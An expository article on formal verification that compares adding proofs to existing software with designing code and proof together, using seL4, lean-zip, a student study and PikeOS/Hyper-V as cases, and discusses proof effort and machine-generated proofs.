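# Retrofitting Formal Guarantees and Designing Systems for Verification

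## What a formal guarantee consists of and when it can be built

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a computer system behaves. Engineers describe, in a language with an exact meaning, what the system must or must not do. They then prove that the system fits the description and have a computer program check every step of the proof. The result, a formal guarantee, covers every input and sequence of events within the scope of the description, including those that nobody thought to test.

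Computer scientists wrote such proofs by hand for small programs from the 1940s onwards. By 2009 a research team had a machine-checked proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, and cloud providers and aircraft manufacturers now use related methods. Some AI safety researchers want comparable guarantees for AI systems. However, engineers built nearly all the software in use, and nearly every AI model, without a proof in mind. The practical question is therefore whether they can add a guarantee to an existing system or have to design the system and its proof together, and how much effort each approach takes.

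### The parts of a guarantee

Every formal guarantee has a specification, an implementation, a proof and a set of assumptions. The specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do, in a form that a proof can refer to. The implementation is the system itself, usually program code, and the proof shows that it meets the specification. The assumptions are about all the parts that the proof does not cover but that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. Engineers call these parts the trusted computing base, which usually includes the processor and often the compiler that turns the program into machine instructions.

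In 2026, ten AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib. They used Lean, a programming language that is also a theorem prover, meaning software that checks every step of a formal proof (Isabelle and Rocq are others). One of lean-zip's main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing the result returns the original data. This is a strong property, but two functions that left the data unchanged would also satisfy it. Proving that other programs can open the compressed files requires further theorems about the compression format, and lean-zip has some of those.

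In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes tested how well the proofs held up in practice by having an AI agent attack the code with fuzzers, programs that bombard software with malformed inputs. After 105 million runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the verified code and two bugs outside it. One was in the archive reader, which had no proofs. It used the file size in an archive's header without checking it, so a 156-byte archive with an absurd size in its header made the program run out of memory and crash. The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program depends on. When the program requested almost 2<sup>64</sup> bytes of memory, the runtime added 24 bytes for its own bookkeeping, the sum wrapped around to about 23, and the program then copied its input into a buffer that was far too small. No theorem about lean-zip could have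 ruled out this bug, because the runtime is part of the trusted computing base.

Fonseca and colleagues had seen the same pattern in 2017 in three verified distributed systems (programs that run across several machines). They found 16 bugs, according to their abstract, which Jones (2017) posted to a mailing list in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. According to a passage that Jones had left out and Faria (2017) posted in reply, the team spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered and found none. The bugs were in the specifications, in auxiliary tools and in the thin layer of unverified code around the protocols.

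The theorem prover is itself part of the trusted computing base. Its designers limit the risk by having a kernel, a small program, check every step of a proof, however the proof was produced. A sceptic can write a second kernel and check the proof again, and the developers of Lean (2026) list several that outsiders can run. Users can still enlarge the trusted base without noticing. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a "proof" of a few lines that Lean accepted. It uses an option that lets Lean accept a claim by running compiled code instead of checking the claim in the kernel. The compiled code for one string operation gave a different answer from the operation's logical definition, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction. The kernel was not at fault, and anyone could see that the proof depended on the compiler by running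 a command that lists a theorem's axioms.

### How the proof works

Most proofs about programs rely on invariants, which are facts about a system's state that every operation must preserve. *Re-CorC-ing KeY*, by Bordis, Cleophas and colleagues, gives the example of a loop that looks for a value in an array known to contain it. The loop starts at the last position and moves back one place at a time until it reaches the value. Its invariant is that the value occurs nowhere in the stretch already passed. This holds at the start, when that stretch is empty. Each move preserves it, because the program moves on only from a position that holds something else. The loop must also end, because the position falls by one each time and the value is somewhere in the part not yet passed. This argument holds for an array of any length.

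Finding the invariant is the hard part. If it is too weak, the proof fails even though the program is correct. In a large system, the important invariants concern shared data, and they take a lot of work to prove. Klein, Andronick and colleagues point out in *seL4* that engineers have to show that nothing in the system breaks these invariants, including a great deal of code that never touches the data on purpose.

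Refinement is a proof that an abstract description of a system allows every behaviour of a more detailed one. For example, an abstract description of a scheduler, the part of an operating system that chooses which task runs next, might allow any ready task to run. Code that always picks the ready task with the highest priority refines that description, but code that sometimes picks a task still waiting for data does not. Once engineers have a refinement proof, they can prove many further properties of the short abstract description and know that the code has them too. However, Klein and colleagues warn that some security properties, such as the absence of hidden channels for leaking information, may need more detail than the abstract description has.

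Model checking is an automatic search through the states of a system, or of a model of it, for a violation of the specification. It requires less from users than a theorem prover does, but the number of states can grow too large for any search to handle. A result about a model also applies to the code only if the two match. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) reports that mismatches are common. In ZooKeeper, a coordination service for distributed systems, several concurrent operations carry out what the protocol treats as one indivisible action. Model checking the protocol alone cannot find bugs that arise when those operations interleave.

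A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A formal guarantee can be one piece of that evidence, but none of these methods establishes by itself that a system is safe to use.

### One line of C, two repairs

Klein and colleagues illustrate the gap between testing and proof with a fragment of the programming language C, in which x, y and z are integers:

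`if (x < y) z = x/y else z = y/x`

A tester tries x = 4 and y = 2. The condition is false, and the program computes 2/4. With x = 8 and y = 16, the condition is true, and the program computes 8/16. These two tests run every line and take both branches, so a test coverage tool would report 100%. But the program still divides by zero in one branch when x = 0 and y = −1, and in the other when x = −1 and y = 0.

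Any competent tester would find those inputs in a fragment this short. But testing every possible input is impractical, because two 32-bit integers have 2<sup>64</sup> combinations, and a machine that tested a billion a second would need almost 600 years. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970), in *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition*, concluded that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs "but never to show their absence", and that programmers must reason from a program's internal structure instead. In this fragment, the program computes x/y only when x is less than y, so that division fails exactly when y is zero and x is negative. It computes y/x only when x is at least y, so that division fails exactly when x is zero and y is zero or negative. If neither input is ever zero, neither division can fail.

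Suppose now that the line is in a function that a large program has relied on for years. An engineer can add a precondition, a requirement that both inputs be non-zero on entry, which makes the proof for the function trivial. But the engineer then has to find every call to the function and prove that it never passes a zero. Some callers will have computed the value two lines earlier. Others will have received it from another function or a file, and the engineer has to trace it further back. If a caller can pass a zero, somebody has to decide what the program should do, perhaps long after the people who knew have left.

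An engineer who wants the guarantee from the start can give the function an input type whose only values are non-zero integers. Code can create such a value only through a check, and a program that passes an ordinary integer to the function will not compile. Each caller's author therefore handles the zero case when writing the call, and nobody has to search for callers later. Introducing the type ten years later would require changing every existing caller, which may not be feasible.

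The non-zero type is stricter than necessary, since x = 0 and y = 5 is harmless. It also allows the most negative 32-bit integer to be divided by −1, because neither input is zero. The result is too large for a signed 32-bit integer, and the behaviour is undefined in C. Whether a guarantee covers this case depends on whether the specification rules out only division by zero or all undefined behaviour.

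### Four routes to a guarantee

Searching the callers is post-hoc verification, which means proving properties of a system that was built without the proof in mind. Choosing the non-zero type at the start is co-designed verification, in which engineers develop the system, its specification and its proof together and may change any of them to suit the others.

Two further routes change part of an existing system. In partitioning, engineers restructure the system so that a small, separately assured part enforces the property they want. For example, they might send every call to the division function through a short gate that returns an error if the divisor is zero, and then prove the gate correct. They must also show that no code can reach the division without passing through the gate. In replacement, engineers swap a component for a new one written so that it can be proved correct. A new division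 function with the same name and arguments would need a specification of what happens on a zero, and the existing callers would have to handle that behavior.

Real projects mix these routes. A team that sets out to verify code as it stands will usually fix the bugs it finds, which can easily lead to rewriting whatever is hard to prove correct. A proof that comes after the design doesn't show which route a team took either, because the designers may have prepared for it. *Correctness-by-Construction and Post-hoc Verification*, by ter Beek, Hähnle and Schaefer, calls post-hoc verification "notoriously difficult" and describes a practice among hardware engineers called design for verification, in which they choose languages and design patterns that make a later proof realistic. Verifying afterwards without such preparation is hard but common, and Bordis (2025) describes it as the typical way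 of ensuring that safety-critical software does what it should.

### Correctness by construction

The idea of co-design is older than most of the tools. Dijkstra argued in 1970 that programmers who leave the proof until the program is complete can expect "severe troubles", and that they should confine themselves to programs they can reason about instead of looking for ways to prove arbitrary ones. In *The Humble Programmer*, Dijkstra (1972) advised the programmer to "let correctness proof and program grow hand in hand". Asking first what a convincing proof would look like narrows the choice of programs. This approach became known as correctness by construction. In its strict form, the programmer starts with a precondition and a postcondition (what must be true before and after the program runs), puts a placeholder between them, and replaces the placeholder with real code one small step at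 a time. Each step follows a refinement rule and adds a small proof obligation.

That makes it a kind of co-designed verification, though a narrow one, because the specification comes first and the code has to follow it. Dijkstra also claimed that producing a program and its proof together would take less effort than producing the program alone. In his 1972 lecture, he looked forward to building nearly bug-free systems before the end of the decade, with a few per cent of the labour then required, but this did not happen.

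A later and looser version had more commercial success. The British company Praxis used the name for a process in which engineers write the specification in a formal notation, check each document as early as possible, and prove selected properties of the code. Hall (2007), in *Realising the Benefits of Formal Methods*, argues from experience with analysis tools that showing a well-constructed program to be correct is far easier than analysing a badly constructed one for its many flaws. This is plausible, because a proof has to deal with every case, and a good structure keeps the cases and their interactions few. Hall reports 0.04 defects per thousand lines for one Praxis project, against an average of 1.05 for organisations at the highest of five levels on a standard scale of process maturity. This comparison is weak evidence, however, because it covers only one project, and Praxis may also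 have had better engineers or clearer requirements.

Hall is in any case a surprising source to cite in support of proof, because the same article dismisses "proving programs correct" as an impossible goal and attributes software quality to decisions made much earlier, in requirements and design. It also doubts that refinement describes real design work, since specifications idealise, and a single operation in a specification may end up spread over several machines running bought-in products. On this view, the benefit of construction comes mostly from careful specification and would remain even if nobody finished a proof.

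### An experiment with ten students

Controlled comparisons of the two approaches are rare. *Comparing Correctness-by-Construction with Post-Hoc Verification* (Runge, Thüm and colleagues, 2020) reports one with ten students from a software quality course in Braunschweig, most of whom had worked as programmers in industry. Each student wrote and verified two programs of under ten lines, one to find the largest element of an array and one to compute a quotient and remainder without using division. They used CorC, a tool the research group had built for stepwise construction, for one program and KeY, which verifies finished Java programs, for the other. CorC runs KeY in the background, so the proving power was about the same. The researchers supplied the preconditions and postconditions, allowed 30 minutes per task, and examined 347 intermediate versions of the code.

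With KeY, eight of the ten final programs had no defects in the code, and the students verified two of them. With CorC, four programs had no defects and the students verified three of those, while two students never completed a program. The main obstacle with both tools was the loop invariant. No student verified a program in KeY at the first attempt, even when the code was correct. Some rewrote correct code, in one case up to ten times, because they did not realise that only the invariant was wrong. Five students said they would use CorC for verification, and four chose KeY. Most thought CorC was better for avoiding or fixing defects, because it ties each failure to a particular statement. They liked KeY for its familiar Java syntax.

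These results are weak evidence for either approach. The difference between three verified programs and two is one student's work on one afternoon. If the tools made no difference and the twenty programs were independent, a gap as large as eight to four in correct code would still occur by chance about one time in six. The groups were also uneven, with six students in one and four in the other, so each tool had a different mix of tasks. *Teaching Correctness-by-Construction and Post-hoc Verification* (Runge, Bordis and colleagues, 2021) describes a second study, which moved the exercise online. Across the two studies, with 23 students in all, Bordis and colleagues report that most preferred CorC and that weak invariants remained a common problem. The researchers also tried the tools on 40 small methods and proved all 40 with CorC and 34 with KeY, at similar computing effort. But the CorC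 versions contained extra intermediate specifications, and the researchers did not count the work of writing them.

The main limitation, which a larger sample would not remove, is that the students using KeY were verifying code they had written minutes before and could change at will. An engineer working on a large program that other people wrote and customers already depend on has neither advantage, and the choice between retrofitting and redesign matters most in that situation.

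### Why costs are hard to compare

Industrial projects do have systems of realistic size, but the labour they took is not directly comparable because they prove different properties under different assumptions. Showing that a program never divides by zero and showing that it does exactly what a full specification requires are both called "verification", but the second can take many times the labour. A team also has less to do if it leaves the start-up code or the compiler out of the proof.

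Proof effort is usually measured in person-years, but what a person can prove in a year changes as tools change. In the 2000s, people wrote proofs line by line with some help from automation. The agents that produced lean-zip did most of that work themselves, so an old figure is a poor guide to how much human work the same proof would take today.

The effort reported for a proof also depends on what is counted. Klein and colleagues put the seL4 proof at about 20 person-years, with about 9 spent on tools, libraries and other groundwork and 11 on the proof specific to that kernel. They expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take 6. People can therefore quote either 20 or 6 person-years for much the same theorem, depending on how demanding they want formal verification to look. In *An empirical research agenda for understanding formal methods productivity*, Jeffery, Staples and colleagues,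 some of whom had worked on seL4, listed more than thirty open questions about what determines this effort and found little evidence on any of them.

The published record also favours successful projects. Bicarregui, Fitzgerald and colleagues, in *Industrial Practice in Formal Methods*, collected data on 62 industrial projects, mostly from participants. Only half the projects reported on cost, and among those, five times as many saw a reduction as an increase. Quality improved in 92% of projects, and none reported a decline. But Bicarregui and colleagues warn that their sample may over-represent their own contacts. In about 85% of the responses, project staff already had experience with formal methods, unlike staff at a company trying them for the first time. Interviews have a similar bias. Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues (2025) spoke to 14 experienced users of Dafny, a language with a built-in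 verifier, who had kept using a tool that most developers have never taken up. Three quarters of the respondents to Bicarregui and colleagues said they would use similar methods again, yet very few published reports describe a second use. Some second projects may have gone unreported and others may never have started, but companies seldom publish their reasons for giving up a method.

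## seL4, a kernel designed together with its proof

seL4 is one of the best-documented cases of co-designed verification. It is a microkernel for embedded systems, written by a team at the Australian research institute NICTA and its university partners. The kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault there can corrupt every program on the machine. A microkernel contains only the functions that need this access and leaves the rest, such as file systems, to ordinary programs. seL4 consisted of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly.

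Klein and colleagues proved that the C code behaves only in ways that an abstract specification allows. They completed the proof on 29 July 2009, a date that seL4's users and developers still celebrate, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*. The kernel is small but not simple, because the functions that remain in a microkernel depend heavily on one another. Klein and colleagues describe this interdependence as a consequence of leaving everything else out. It affected seL4's design and explains much of the effort needed to change the kernel.

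### One prototype for two teams

Operating-system developers tend to work up from the hardware, because speed depends on using it well, while people who write proofs prefer to work down from a simple model. The seL4 project had both groups work on the same prototype of the kernel, written in Haskell, a programming language whose programs resemble mathematical definitions.

The developers connected the prototype to a hardware simulator, and programs compiled for the real kernel ran on it unchanged, including part of an embedded operating system called Iguana. They wrote the prototype in a subset of Haskell that a tool could translate into the language of the theorem prover Isabelle, so the proof engineers could reason about the design while it was still changing. When a proof failed because of the design, the two groups discussed a fix and its likely effect on performance, revised the prototype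 and translated it again.

The project produced three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification, 4,900 lines of Isabelle, covers what each kernel call does. The executable specification, which the tool generated from 5,700 lines of Haskell, adds the algorithms and data structures. The developers wrote the third, the C code, by hand, using the Haskell prototype as a guide. They could not ship the Haskell version because Haskell programs need a support system that is much bigger than seL4 and reclaims memory at times unacceptable in a real-time system. Generating the C automatically would have made the proof easier but ruled out most hand optimisation.

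The guarantee depends on the C code being translated correctly into Isabelle, but not the Haskell, because the final theorem relates the abstract specification to the C code and the Haskell is only an intermediate step. To get the C translation right, the team built a detailed model of C in which memory is a function from addresses to bytes, and derived everything else from that.

The scheduler shows how the levels differ. The abstract specification lets it pick any ready thread (a single strand of a running program). The executable specification adds a set of queues, which the scheduler searches from the highest priority down, and the C code implements those queues with arrays and pointers. The queues repeat information already held in each thread's own record. This makes the search fast, but the engineers had to prove that the two copies always agree.

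### Matching every step

The team proved each refinement by forward simulation. They first defined a relation *R* between the states of the detailed kernel and those of the abstract one, which holds when two states represent the same situation. For example, *R* might match a linked list in memory with a tree in the abstract specification. They then proved that whenever *R* holds between a detailed state *s* and an abstract state *σ*, and the detailed kernel can step from *s* to *s′*, the abstract kernel can step from *σ* to some state *σ′* such that *R* holds between *s′* and *σ′*.

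If the two kernels start in matching states, every run of the detailed kernel, however long, has a matching abstract run. *R* also requires that everything a user program can observe be identical in both kernels, so no program can observe behavior that the abstract specification rules out. Between kernel calls, user programs in the model can make arbitrary changes to any memory they can access, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones.

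Klein and colleagues connected the abstract specification to the C code with two proofs, one from the abstract to the executable specification and one from the executable specification to the C code. The proofs also show that the kernel never crashes and that every call to it finishes, as long as the team's assumptions hold. In 2009, the team assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the code managing the processor's caches were correct. They also assumed that about 1,200 lines of start-up code correctly put the kernel into a state that matches the specification.

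### Design choices that reduced the proof

About 80% of the properties the team proved concern preserving invariants, so the designers tried to reduce the number of invariants or the number of places where code could break one.

seL4 uses explicit memory management. Most kernels have a built-in policy for allocating the memory they use, but seL4 leaves allocation to applications with the right authority. These applications hold regions of free memory and call the kernel to turn parts of them into particular objects, such as thread records. The engineers had to prove that this mechanism was safe, for example that each new object fits inside its free region and overlaps no other object, but not that any allocation policy was sensible. An application that allocates memory for a whole system is still part of that system's trusted computing base, but engineers can verify it separately.

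Reusing memory is harder, because the kernel must not recycle a region while anything still refers to it. Programs in seL4 access objects through capabilities, tokens that identify an object and grant rights to it, and the kernel keeps a tree recording which capability was derived from which. A chain of invariants implies that if the capability for a free region has no children in this tree, nothing can still refer to an object there. The kernel can therefore check that a region is safe to reuse with a single pointer comparison instead of searching all of memory. seL4 needs this reasoning in only one place in the code, whereas conventional allocation would require similar reasoning in many.

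The designers also removed nearly all concurrency. Suppose kernel code does A, then X, then B, and other activities can run during X. A must leave the system in a state that suits all of them, and each of them must preserve whatever B relies on. seL4 avoids these requirements by handling one event at a time. Interrupts, which are signals from hardware that needs a response, normally wait until the kernel has finished its current call.

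Most calls are short enough for that, but deleting an object can take almost unlimited time. The developers therefore added a few points at which the code checks for waiting interrupts. If it finds one, the kernel leaves the call, handles the interrupt and then restarts the call, checking all its preconditions again. The kernel records how far the deletion has got, so it can resume without losing work. As a result, the engineers never had to consider an interrupt handler running in the middle of another operation, though interrupts sometimes wait a little longer.

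Limiting the proof to one processor meant that two parts of the kernel could never change the same data at the same time. Moving all device drivers except a simple timer out of the kernel kept their code out of the proof. The kernel turns each device's interrupts into messages to its driver, which runs as an ordinary program.

Finally, the programmers accepted a restricted form of C. The most far-reaching rule was that code could not take the address of a local variable. This let the engineers treat local variables as separate from the rest of memory, because writing through a pointer could never change one. The programmers also gave up calls through function pointers, `goto` statements and `switch` cases that fall through to the next. To pack several values into one machine word, they wrote a tool that generated the C code together with an Isabelle proof of its correctness. The generated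 code was smaller and faster than what the compiler produced for C's built-in bitfields.

UCLA Secure Unix, a 1970s attempt to verify a kernel, needed simplifications that made the system about ten times slower. seL4 took 224 processor cycles to pass a message one way, while hand-written assembly code in a comparable kernel took 206. In 2009 the proof did not yet cover seL4's optimised message-passing code, but it now does, at least on the 32-bit Arm board listed in the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*. These design choices were therefore compatible with good performance, but making them in a finished conventional kernel would require rewriting much of it.

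### What the proof took and what it found

Klein and colleagues give the following breakdown of the labour:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 0.3 |
| Haskell prototype, including design, documentation and testing | 2 |
| C code | 0.2 |
| Reusable tools, proof libraries and other groundwork | 9 |
| First refinement proof (abstract to executable specification) | 8 |
| Second refinement proof (executable specification to C) | just under 3 |

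Design and programming took about 2.5 person-years, roughly an eighth of the time spent on proof. The complete proof, including its libraries and generated parts, was about 200,000 lines long. In the first refinement, 80% of the effort went into establishing invariants and 20% into matching the steps of the two descriptions. The second refinement took less effort because the prototype already closely resembled the C code and the engineers could reuse the invariants from the first.

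The team forecast that a new kernel built and proved in the same way would take 8 person-years, including 2 for design and programming. That is about twice what a standard cost model predicts for writing ordinary, unproved code of this size. The team assumed that the tools would need no further work and that the kernel-specific proof would take little more than half as long as the first time. Experienced people might manage that, but the team had no second kernel on which to test the forecast.

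Estimates of how much more a verified kernel costs depend on the comparison. *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, puts the cost at about five times that of good conventional engineering. *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff*, a 2016 post by microkerneldude, a blogger from the seL4 team, puts it at two to three times that of Pistachio, an earlier unverified microkernel. The 2009 accounts can support either figure. seL4 and its own proof took about 13.5 person-years, a little over twice the 6 that Pistachio took. With the tools and libraries, the total is 22.5, between five and six times the 4 person-years that the cost model predicts.

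The first refinement led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half of these corrected faults in the algorithms or the design, such as a missing check on data from a user program, or a side effect in the middle of an operation that broke an invariant elsewhere. The others made the proof easier.

Before the second refinement began, several student projects and ongoing work on an x86 version of the kernel had exposed 16 defects in the C code. The proof exposed another 144. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification, or places that a programmer had forgotten to update after a change. For instance, one piece of code checked for a waiting interrupt by testing for zero, although the hardware signals "none" with the value 255. None of the 160 was a flaw in an underlying algorithm, because the first refinement had already dealt with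 those, but many could still have crashed the kernel or created a security hole.

These numbers are the project's best evidence for designing code and proof together. The engineers found the deep mistakes in a short prototype that the designers were still willing to change. Klein and colleagues say being able to rearrange code in discussion with the designers was essential to finishing on time. Nobody ran the same project without that freedom, so its value in person-years is unknown.

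### Why invariants set the price of a change

The proof has to change whenever the verified code does. Klein and colleagues could not give a general figure for the effort this takes, but they describe several changes they made during the project. The easiest were local optimisations with no visible effect on behaviour, which needed little proof work, roughly in proportion to the size of the change. They also added a system call that carries out a fixed sequence of existing calls in one go, which took a day to design and write and less than a person-week to prove.

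A much larger change turned the first, limited version of the kernel into the full one, adding interrupts, separate address spaces and the page tables of Arm processors. It modified about 12% of the existing Haskell code and added another 37%. The design and programming took several person-months, and the new proof work took 1.5 to 2 person-years, or about 32% of the time already spent on verification. Few of the old invariants needed more than minor adjustments, but the new features required many new ones. The engineers had to show that the whole kernel preserved these, including the older code.

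After finishing the first refinement, the team added reply capabilities to make calls between programs more efficient. When one program calls another and waits for an answer, seL4 gives the receiver a reply capability, a single-use token that lets it respond. This change affected less than 5% of the code but took about one person-year to re-verify, or 17% of the original proof effort. In proportion to the code involved, it took at least five times as much effort as the large change.

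The reason is that creating or deleting a capability is safe only under many conditions, and until then the kernel had done so only in carefully controlled circumstances. But it creates and deletes reply capabilities during ordinary message passing. The engineers therefore had to prove the same conditions on many new code paths, and the conditions did not hold on some of them. In those cases, they had to write special-case proofs or change existing invariants, then prove each changed invariant again for the entire kernel.

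A simplified calculation shows why the number of lines changed is a poor guide to the proof work required. If a kernel has *n* operations and *k* invariants, the engineers have to prove that each operation preserves each invariant, which gives *n* × *k* facts. A new operation adds *k* facts, and a new invariant adds *n*. Altering an existing invariant means checking *n* facts again, along with every other proof that relied on the old version. Software can prove many of these facts automatically, but seL4 has more than 150 invariants across its specifications, and most of them are connected. A change of a few lines that affects a central invariant can therefore require more proof work than a thousand-line change that affects none.

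Later measurements fit this account but do not settle it. Klein and colleagues found that the effort a proof took grew in proportion to its length in lines. However, the length of a single lemma's proof (a lemma is an intermediate theorem) grew roughly with the square of the number of definitions its statement involved. The rate of growth varied widely between projects, and the pattern was usually much weaker unless the researchers excluded definitions that the proof never used. In a broader survey of about 200 collections of Isabelle proofs, only about 50 clearly showed the same relationship, though work on software verification was prominent among them.

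### The proofs since 2009

The team used the original theorem to prove two more properties. Integrity means that no program can change data without authorisation, and confidentiality means that no program can learn information without it. They proved both for the abstract specification, which was much easier than working on the code, and used refinement to extend the results to the code. An automatic check that the compiled machine code matches the C then removed the compiler from the trusted computing base. Heiser (2026) points out that the compiler is hundreds of thousands of lines long and probably has bugs. The proofs, including some about programs that run on top of the kernel, had grown to more than 600,000 lines by the time seL4 flew in a Boeing helicopter.

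Each processor family needs its own version of the proofs. The correctness proof for RISC-V processors dates from June 2020, and the last of their security proofs from December 2021 (Heiser, *The seL4 Report*, 2022). The equivalent set for 64-bit Arm was complete in 2026. One difficulty came from virtual processors and floating-point units, according to Ryan Barry of Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification (seL4 Foundation, *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts*, 2026). They keep data in physical registers, where it may remain after the kernel switches to another program. The confidentiality proof has to rule out leaks by this route, and the engineers had to develop new proof techniques to do so.

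The largest new feature is a scheduling system for real-time tasks of different importance that share one processor. It required changes throughout the kernel. The team finished the first of two refinement proofs for it in January 2022 and the full correctness proof for RISC-V in 2026. The proof for 64-bit Arm was still in progress in July 2026.

Those four years are calendar time rather than labour, and few figures for maintenance labour have been published. Gerwin (2015), a member of the proof team, told the project's mailing list that updating the proofs was significant but sustainable work, and called predicting how much work it would take "a bit of a black art". Anyone who wanted a verified feature that was not already planned would have to pay for it. Proofcraft is now separating the processor-specific parts of the proofs from the rest to reduce this work.

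The work of updating proofs also affects ordinary engineering decisions. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a constant that marks the top of the memory available to programs. On some platforms it is the last usable address, and on others it is the first unusable one. The developers kept it and added a second, consistent constant, because correcting the first would have broken existing programs and required changes to the proofs.

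Nobody has found a functional correctness defect in seL4's verified code since 2009, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*. Unverified versions of the kernel have had defects, including one on x86 processors that let programs crash the system. That bug affected every version from 4.0.0 to 13.0.0, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025). The comparison is useful because the same community writes both kinds of code, although the unverified features may also be harder to get right.

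Verified versions have also had defects in the parts that the proofs assume are correct. Klein and colleagues said in 2009 that they relied on testing for the operations that keep the processor's caches consistent. In July 2026, the seL4 Foundation fixed a bug in those operations on 32-bit Arm, which affected all earlier releases and could let a program with the right capabilities crash the system. The same update fixed an error in the code that switches between programs, which the proofs also do not cover. That error could let one program overwrite another's register value. For the next release, the developers audited the code outside the proofs, and seL4 Foundation News credits the AI company Anthropic with reporting a number of the issues they fixed.

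Several important features were still unverified in 2026:

- **Several processor cores.** seL4 runs on multicore machines, but the proofs cover only one core. Proofcraft is working on a version with a separate kernel on each core, and another group has a prototype in which a single core runs the kernel for all the others.
- **Start-up code.** The proofs still begin once the kernel is running.
- **Direct memory access by devices.** Many devices can read and write memory without going through the processor. The proofs do not cover the hardware that restricts which memory they can reach, so moving drivers out of the kernel does not by itself contain a faulty device.
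- **Timing.** A program may be able to infer another's secrets from how long operations take, and the confidentiality proof does not exclude this. Researchers at the University of New South Wales are working on a proof that would. Their earlier approach repeatedly broke the existing correctness proofs, and they had to rethink it.

The guarantee also applies only to particular hardware. *The Next 700 Verified seL4 Platforms* (Klein, 2025) lists five RISC-V platforms that could run seL4, only one of which had a verified version in 2024. The project is trying to automate the proofs for new platforms.

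### Machine-written proofs

People wrote most of the seL4 proofs by hand, so software that can write them could considerably reduce the work involved. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this on seL4 itself. The researchers trained a small language model on about 26,000 of the project's theorems, with their proofs broken into single steps. To prove a new theorem, the model suggests many possible next steps and Isabelle tries each one. Other tools discard results that are duplicates or have a counterexample, and the search continues from the most promising of the rest. If the search gets stuck, Isabelle's standard automatic prover, Sledgehammer, tries to finish the proof. Isabelle checks every step, so a bad suggestion can waste time but can't make the finished proof invalid.

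With the better of two models, the system proved 2,167 theorems, or 77.6% of the benchmark, while Sledgehammer alone proved 40.3%. The system proved only about 20% of the theorems whose human proofs exceeded ten lines. The theorems it proved account for 36.2% of the lines of human proof in the benchmark, which is a better measure of the work saved than 77.6% because longer proofs take more labour.

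He and colleagues also estimate that the system would save 79.8% of proof-writing effort if people wrote the beginning of each proof that it could not complete alone. But this average counts a one-line proof as much as a hundred-line one. Theorems that the system proved without help account for 77.6 of those percentage points, so human help added only about two.

The benchmark also leaves out much of the work that seL4 required. People had already written the specifications, theorem statements and supporting lemmas, and had proved the statements. During the original project, the engineers had to find invariants that held and were strong enough to be useful, and about 250 of the changes they made in the first refinement corrected mistakes in the algorithms or the design. A system that proves true statements does not do this work, although faster proof attempts would probably help engineers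 notice false statements sooner.

AI could probably do more for such a project in 2026 than these results show. He and colleagues chose models with at most 7 billion parameters because they are cheap and fast to run, and suggest that a larger model could plan the long proofs. The agents that produced lean-zip had already written a program as well as its proofs. However, a compression library has much less shared state than a kernel, so it has fewer invariants that every operation must preserve.

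## Proving existing code as it stands

The seL4 team could ask the designers what a piece of code was for and change it if the proof became too hard. Engineers who verify a finished system often can do neither. They have to infer the system's intended behavior from its code, its manuals and the way other programs use it, and find the invariants that its programmers relied on but didn't write down. If customers already depend on the code, the engineers may have to verify it without changing it.

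*Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent guesses a function's precondition and a model checker tests the guess. In a small example, a C function called `read_u32` takes a pointer and combines the four bytes stored there into one number, without checking that four bytes are available. The agent first proposes that the pointer must not be null. The model checker finds a counterexample, a valid pointer to fewer than four bytes, which makes the function read past the end of the data.

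This could be a bug in the function or a gap in the proposed precondition, and the function's code doesn't show which. The agent therefore looks at the callers. Every caller inside the program checks the length first, so the agent strengthens the precondition to "four readable bytes", and the proof succeeds. But the function is public, and some other program might pass it a shorter buffer. The fault would then lie with either the function or that program, depending on what the author expected of callers, which the author never wrote down.

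Engineers who derive a specification from the code also risk copying the code's mistakes into it, and then proving only that the program behaves as it already does. *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification* (Baumann, Beckert and colleagues, 2012) warns of this risk, following an attempt to verify a commercial kernel.

### PikeOS and Hyper-V

The kernel was PikeOS, a microkernel used in aircraft and other embedded systems. It was one of two commercial products that a German research project, Verisoft XT, set out to verify in the late 2000s. The other was Hyper-V, Microsoft's hypervisor, a program that lets several operating systems share one machine. Hyper-V had about 100,000 lines of C and 5,000 of assembly, and PikeOS was about a tenth the size. The developers had not written either product with this kind of proof in mind, and the team verifying PikeOS could not modify the code to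 make the proof easier.

Both teams used VCC, a verification tool for C. Engineers write a precondition and postcondition for each function, which together form its contract, and they write invariants for the data structures. These annotations are in the source code, but the ordinary compiler ignores them. VCC turns the annotated code into logical formulas, and an automatic solver tries to prove them. The engineers never write proof steps. If the solver fails, they change the annotations and try again. VCC checks one function at a time, and when that function calls others, VCC relies on their contracts.

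*VCC* (Cohen, Dahlweid and colleagues, 2009) illustrates the method with the record that Hyper-V keeps for each virtual machine. The real record has 98 fields. In a simplified version, an invariant requires that a machine marked "signaled" is also active. The function that sets this mark therefore has a precondition that the machine is active, and VCC checks that the invariant holds again when the function finishes. Several processors can change Hyper-V's data at once, often without locks, so some invariants have to restrict changes as well as states. For example, no thread may remove a machine from the central table while its record is still valid.

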